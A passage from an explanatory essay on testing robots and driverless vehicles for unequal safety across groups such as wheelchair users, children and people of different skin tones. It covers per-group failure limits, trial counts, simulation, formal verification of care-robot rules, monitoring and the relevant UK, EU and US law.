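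To meet the condition of justification, a company must know the risk to each group, whereas a simple limit on risk can be met with an average alone. Suppose a robot injures two people per million encounters, and its makers consider this low enough. If wheelchair users account for one encounter in 100, that average could mean 1.5 injuries per million encounters for everyone else and 51.5 for wheelchair users, a risk 34 times as high. The paper sets no threshold for an acceptable difference. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable but does not fully specify how they should decide.

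The third stage also has weaknesses. Hospital and care-home respondents in the TIAGo study disagreed about what counts as considerate movement, so limits learned in a hospital may not suit a frail person's home. Supervised trials can miss people outside the organisation, such as a neighbour who meets the robot in a shared hallway.

Gradual introduction reveals some problems only after they affect someone. A guide-word session takes a few people an afternoon and can remove hazards before patients or pedestrians encounter them. The resulting list of suspected effects also makes the later stages more informative, because engineers can use it to choose which groups to compare in statistical tests and which properties to prove formally.

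## Testing and verifying the whole robot before deployment

A list of suspected effects gives engineers something to look for, but they still have to measure how the finished robot treats people. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever an obstacle is within 1.5 metres, and engineers test it by replaying recordings and checking each decision. The robot passes because it always stops in time. On a real pavement, a person on foot steps around the stationary robot in two seconds. But a wheelchair user who has no room to pass also stops, and is stuck because the robot keeps waiting for them to move, even though each of its decisions is correct.

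A closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions change what it senses next, would reveal this deadlock. Testers would also have to report results for each group, because the overall average can look harmless. If wheelchair users account for one in 100 encounters and wait 60 seconds while everyone else waits two, the average wait is only 2.6 seconds.

### Failure limits for each group

The same arithmetic applies to safety limits. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, discusses an obstacle detector for driverless trains that may miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. In the example, the detector misses light-skinned people in 1 in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. If 40 per cent of the people encountered have dark skin, the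 average is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.806 in 100 million.

The detector now passes comfortably on average, but it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock therefore requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 million for every skin-colour group. The figures are invented, but the calculation works for any group. Audits of real detectors have found a much clearer disadvantage for children than for dark-skinned people.

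A limit on each group's failure rate does not make the rates equal. If engineers halved the failure rate for dark-skinned people to 1 in 100 million, the detector would pass, although it would still miss them 100 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock also writes that a product's quality must not depend on skin colour, which is a stricter requirement. But a company could meet this requirement by making the detector worse for light-skinned people, so it needs both a limit for each group and a check of the gap in outcomes between groups.

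Wiesbrock's example is about a detector. Anyone testing a whole robot would have to count events that matter to people, such as collisions or being forced into the road.

### How many trials a limit requires

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

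*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million thus takes about 300 million trials per group with no failures. The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 delivery robots would need to collect enough encounters if each robot met 200 people a day and one in 100 of those people used a wheelchair.

| Limit | Trials without a failure | Time, all people together | Time, wheelchair users alone |
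|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Less than a day | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 4 years | 410 years |

A robot also has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 million trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing for one group, but only a 5 per cent chance of passing for ten groups in a row. Wiesbrock also gives a formula for tests that allow some failures. If the robot's true rate is half the limit and the risk of a wrong verdict is 5 per cent in either direction, the formula gives about 3.2 billion trials per group, of which about 22 may fail.

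The assumption that trials are independent is also hard to meet. Ten images of the same person taken within a second are not ten independent trials. If a detector always misses some people and never misses others, 300 million independent trials require 300 million different people.

These numbers rule out physical testing for the rarest and worst outcomes, but not for common ones. If 100 wheelchair users each met a robot 30 times without being blocked, and the encounters were close to independent, the developer could claim a blocking rate below 1 in 1,000. A week at a test site might be enough to run these trials.

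### Simulation and weighted scenarios

For rarer failures, developers need simulation, which can run millions of encounters without endangering anyone. The simulated encounters have to resemble real ones, and each kind has to make up the same share of the total as it does in reality. Wiesbrock illustrates this with software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester whose pictures are mostly of cats measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one whose pictures are mostly of dogs measures 86 per cent. If both weight their results by the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, they both get 90.7 per cent.

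Wiesbrock's method starts by listing everything that can occur where the system will operate, such as weather, track layouts and people. Modellers record how often each item occurs and how the items depend on one another, and a program draws test cases in those proportions. To test the system for one group, the program keeps that group constant in every test case and draws everything else from the situations in which its members appear.

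Weighting test results by how often each group encounters each condition can reveal a gap that a paired test would miss. Suppose a robot fails to notice 1 per cent of people by day and 5 per cent at night, regardless of group. If 20 per cent of encounters with one group happen at night, and 60 per cent of encounters with another, perhaps shift workers, the robot overlooks 1.8 per cent of the first group and 3.4 per cent of the second. A paired test changes only the person and keeps the lighting the same, so it would correctly show that the robot does not respond to group membership, but it would not show that the second group faces more risk.

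With weighting, testers can also need far fewer trials. Suppose a robot fails only when somebody steps out from behind a parked van, which happens in one of 10,000 encounters. Instead of simulating 300 million encounters, testers could simulate just the 30,000 or so in which this happens.

The word "only" is essential here, because if the robot also fails in one of 50 million ordinary encounters, its failure rate is already twice the limit, and the 30,000 simulations would never show it. And if children step out from behind vans three times as often as the testers assumed, a robot that just meets the limit in their calculation fails at three times the limit for children. Wiesbrock's method also assumes that the system is about equally likely to fail in all cases of the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that a rough model of the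 proportions is better than none.

Simulated people also introduce errors. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) replaced the standard pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with ones that behave more like real people. Collisions occurred in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, compared with 23.3 per cent of 2,000 runs with the standard pedestrians. Even the lower rate exceeds that of real traffic. If developers used a realistic model for adults on foot and a crude one for wheelchair users, they might measure a threefold gap in collision rates caused entirely by the difference between the models.

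Testing in simulation can make a detector look less biased than it is. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) filled a town in the CARLA driving simulator with one type of pedestrian at a time and tested a detector on them. The detector consistently did worse with children, whose bodies are smaller, while skin tone and gender made little difference. But almost all of CARLA's pedestrians wear clothes that expose only their faces and hands, so skin tone could have little effect on the result. The differences between groups also shrank as the simulated fog thickened, possibly because the detector then missed nearly everybody.

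### Searching for unequal treatment

Testing randomly drawn scenarios is a slow way to discover a fault nobody suspects. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built scenarios from finely tuned vehicle positions and speeds. In four open driving systems, these scenarios exposed accidents, software failures and traffic violations that random simulation would be unlikely to find. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for weaknesses in Apollo's perception and traced their effects through later modules to the car's safety. Both methods look for danger to anyone, so finding unequal treatment would require a search that compares what happens to different people.

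Very little research has tested a complete driving system for fairness. *Bias Behind the Wheel* describes itself as a fairness test of autonomous driving systems, but it tested only eight pedestrian detectors. Two years later, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still knew of no comprehensive fairness evaluation of a whole system. In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, they proposed one based on paired tests in simulation. The car should drive identically whatever the pedestrian's age, gender or skin tone, and any difference counts as a fault.

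Tang and colleagues tried the method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator. In one scenario, a woman and a girl stood on a crossing, the woman in front of the car and the girl in the next lane. The car approached at 100 kilometres an hour, too fast to stop, and tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. In another scenario, it hit a person instead of a wild boar. Tang and colleagues present these as typical cases but don't report how many scenarios they ran or how many faults they found.

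The first result may show only that the car swerves away from whoever is straight ahead, not that it is biased against children. Testers could check by swapping the two pedestrians. If the car hits the girl in 90 of 100 runs in both arrangements, it is responding to something about her, such as her height. If it hits her in 90 runs in one arrangement and 10 in the other, it is responding to position. The scenario is also extreme, whereas most indirect values would appear in ordinary encounters where the car has time to brake.

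Larger test programmes report results by manoeuvre. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 types of scenario. Among those it failed was a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the street away from a marked crossing. In *Part II* (2026), it collided in 55 of 99 simulated encounters with a left-turning vehicle. At marked crossings it was overcautious, and in 71 per cent of cases it waited several seconds after the person had crossed. The software version may have changed between the two tests, but the results suggest that how well the car responds to people depends on where they cross, as in the Tempe crash. Repeating each crossing scenario with a child, an adult and a wheelchair user would also give results by group.

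For other robots, Civic and Responsible AI summarises the closest example, the simulation of an assistive robot that performed differently with people of different waist circumferences. The robot and the simulated person moved together, so the test was closed-loop. It also compared groups, but only by one physical trait.

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, developed a more powerful search, though for fairness between robots, not between people. Their program tests teams of learning agents in simple simulated games, such as three predators chasing one prey. It keeps the episodes in which the agents' rewards are most unequal, varies and recombines them, and spends its budget of 18,000 episodes per run on the most promising candidates. Across three games and two learning algorithms, it found about three times as many unfair episodes as the best competing method. It measures fairness with Jain's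 index,

(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n*(*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)),

where *xᵢ* is the reward of agent *i*. The index is 1 if all rewards are equal and 1/*n* if one agent gets everything.

A developer could apply the same search to people by letting *xᵢ* stand for the service each person receives. If a hospital robot answers ten calls each from two patients but only one from a third, Jain's index is 0.73. The index does not identify who received less, and a single low score may not be part of a pattern, so the developer would need to check whether the neglected patient is usually the one with, say, the quietest voice. Because the search deliberately seeks out failures, the developer would also need a representative sample to estimate how often they occur in use.

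### Proving that a robot follows a rule

Formal verification either proves that a rule always holds in a mathematical model of the robot or produces a case in which it does not, so it does not rely on sampling. Bremner and colleagues used it to check a robot's decisions against Asimov's laws. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to verify rules based on these five kinds of norm, called SLEEC rules after their initials. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users first agree on the rules in ordinary language, and the team then writes them in a formal notation.

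One of their rules is for a home robot that assists people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When the robot registers a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not make it during those four minutes.

Automated checks found two problems with this rule before any robot used it. First, it conflicts with another rule, which requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, if a person falls and refuses help and the alarm goes off a minute later. Second, the robot would never call for unconscious people, because they cannot agree to the call. The revised rule forbids the call for only one minute, and only if the person is responsive and does not agree.

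The team can then check a design against the rule. In their example, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before it dealt with emergencies. The verification program found a run in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell. The robot took three minutes to abandon the task and two more to get the person's agreement, so it called a minute late. Two reasonable priorities had together delayed help. Testers might never have tried that sequence, so verification can be very good at finding indirect values that arise in the decision logic.

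Like the proof about Asimov's laws, this one depends on perception, because the event "person on floor" occurs in the software only when the perception system reports a fall. A version of the rule in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) makes this more obvious, because its trigger is called "DetectUserFallen". Calinescu and colleagues state that the rules do not constrain how a robot learns about its surroundings. Suppose it detects 98 per cent of falls by people who were walking but only 90 per cent of falls from wheelchairs. The probability that help comes is then

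P(call | fall) = P(detection | fall) × P(call | detection).

Verification raises the last factor to 1 for everybody, which leaves rates of 98 and 90 per cent. The robot's outcomes therefore differ by 8 percentage points even though its rule has been proven.

Repairing the rule also adds a new dependence on perception. The robot now has to judge whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to recognise the answer. A deaf person lying face down may not notice the question. The robot would then treat them as unresponsive and, while following the rule exactly, could call an ambulance that they would have refused.

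Tests of software that enforces such rules during operation can leave out perception in the same way. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a component that monitors a care robot and orders it to act whenever one of nine rules applies. It gave the correct order in all 750 test cases and took 76 milliseconds on average. The conditions came from the test program rather than the robot's sensors, so the result shows that the component applies its rules correctly to the information it receives.

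Under one of the nine rules, the robot encourages a patient who has done fewer repetitions of an exercise than expected. The robot counts repetitions with its camera, so if it undercounts the small movements of a patient with stiff joints, it will urge that patient to do more than prescribed. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's state as ethically respectful when no rule is triggered, so a robot that overlooks a patient in trouble still counts as respectful. The rules also contain technical settings. For example, the code treats 26 degrees or more as "too warm", although a frail patient may suffer at 24.

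Sensors have blind spots that someone could exploit deliberately. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Civic and Responsible AI, small changes to a robot's surroundings led its planner to choose paths that passed its collision checks but ran into objects the sensors could not see.

Verification is still useful because it narrows what testers have to measure. If it shows that the decision logic always responds correctly to a detected fall, the remaining failures come from perception, carrying out the action, or differences between the model and the real software. Testers can then focus their trials on those failures, group by group.

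### Monitoring after release

Some conditions become known only when the robot is in use. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose that robots adjust to people's ethical preferences during operation, within fixed legal and safety limits. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how much it disturbs wildlife or intrudes on residents' privacy may depend on the season and on what local people want. They intend this to complement analysis at the design stage.

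Adjustable preferences make testing before release harder. If customers in one district ask for faster deliveries and the robots there begin to pass people more closely, the test results for the original setting no longer apply. A developer would have to test the extremes of the permitted range for every group. People who never order also need a way to register their preferences, or the robots will adapt only to customers.

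*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitoring, which estimates fairness from observed outcomes with a margin of error, from enforcement, which intervenes to keep fairness within a target range. The shields in *Towards Responsible AI* enforce fairness, and one version can compensate for earlier decisions. If 50 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B received a favourable decision in one period, the shield may allow rates of 50 and 72 per cent in the next. This could be reasonable for delivery slots, but it would be absurd for collisions, because compensating would mean endangering the group that had been safer.

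Monitoring for serious harm works best when it tracks early warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as late braking. Suppose a robot brakes late for 1 per cent of people on foot and 2 per cent of wheelchair users. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent probability takes about 2,300 encounters with each group. The fleet of 1,000 robots described above would meet that many wheelchair users in little more than a day, whereas a trial with ten robots would take almost four months. All of those people would meet the robot before anyone knew of the problem, so monitoring can't replace tests before release.

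Monitoring by group, like fair route planning, requires sensitive data about people. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system in large-scale use that measures fairness by race and ethnicity without exposing individuals' data. However, that system relies on data about members of a service, and pedestrians have not joined one. The problem is easier to solve before release, because volunteers can state their age or disability and consent to the use of that information.

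### What the law requires

None of the main British or EU rules for robots clearly requires a manufacturer to report how safe its robot is for different groups of bystanders. Wiesbrock derives the limit for each group from Article 3 of the German constitution, which forbids disadvantaging people because of characteristics such as race or disability. But Article 3 primarily binds the state and does not prescribe any test.

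The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both aims concern overall safety, so a vehicle could satisfy them if it prevented many deaths among car occupants but caused a few more among wheelchair users. The government may address such differences in the principles, but the Act does not require it to. Operators of self-driving taxi services with a permit under the Act must report on what they do for older and disabled passengers, but not on pedestrians.

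British equality law comes closer, because it requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council that buys robots to patrol its parks might therefore have to ask for test results by group. A private company that runs delivery robots has no equivalent duty to test.

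The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks to everyone in a machine's danger zone, and safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour need an independent assessment. Designs must also allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, but this rule does not cover passers-by. The regulation does not require separate test results for each group of people.

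The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect safety or lead to discrimination. They must also document how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is intended to be used on. This would cover a care robot's patients but might not cover pedestrians who meet a delivery robot, since nobody intends to use the robot on them. Accuracy is also a narrower measure than collision risk or waiting time. These requirements were not due to apply to AI in machinery before August 2027, and the EU has been revising their timetable since November 2025. Cars fall under separate type-approval rules, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly.

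Those rules include a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, which forbids driving systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics when a collision is unavoidable. This rules out a deliberate policy of sparing adults before children. However, a car that hits more children because it detects them later does not break the rule, since it is not weighing lives by age. The regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but this is a single figure for all people combined.

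A US federal standard for automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, is a closer precedent for closed-loop testing by group. It requires tests with both adult and child dummies, including one that runs out from behind parked cars. But the standard applies to the brakes of ordinary new cars, includes no dummy in a wheelchair, and involves far too few runs to reveal anything but a large difference between groups.
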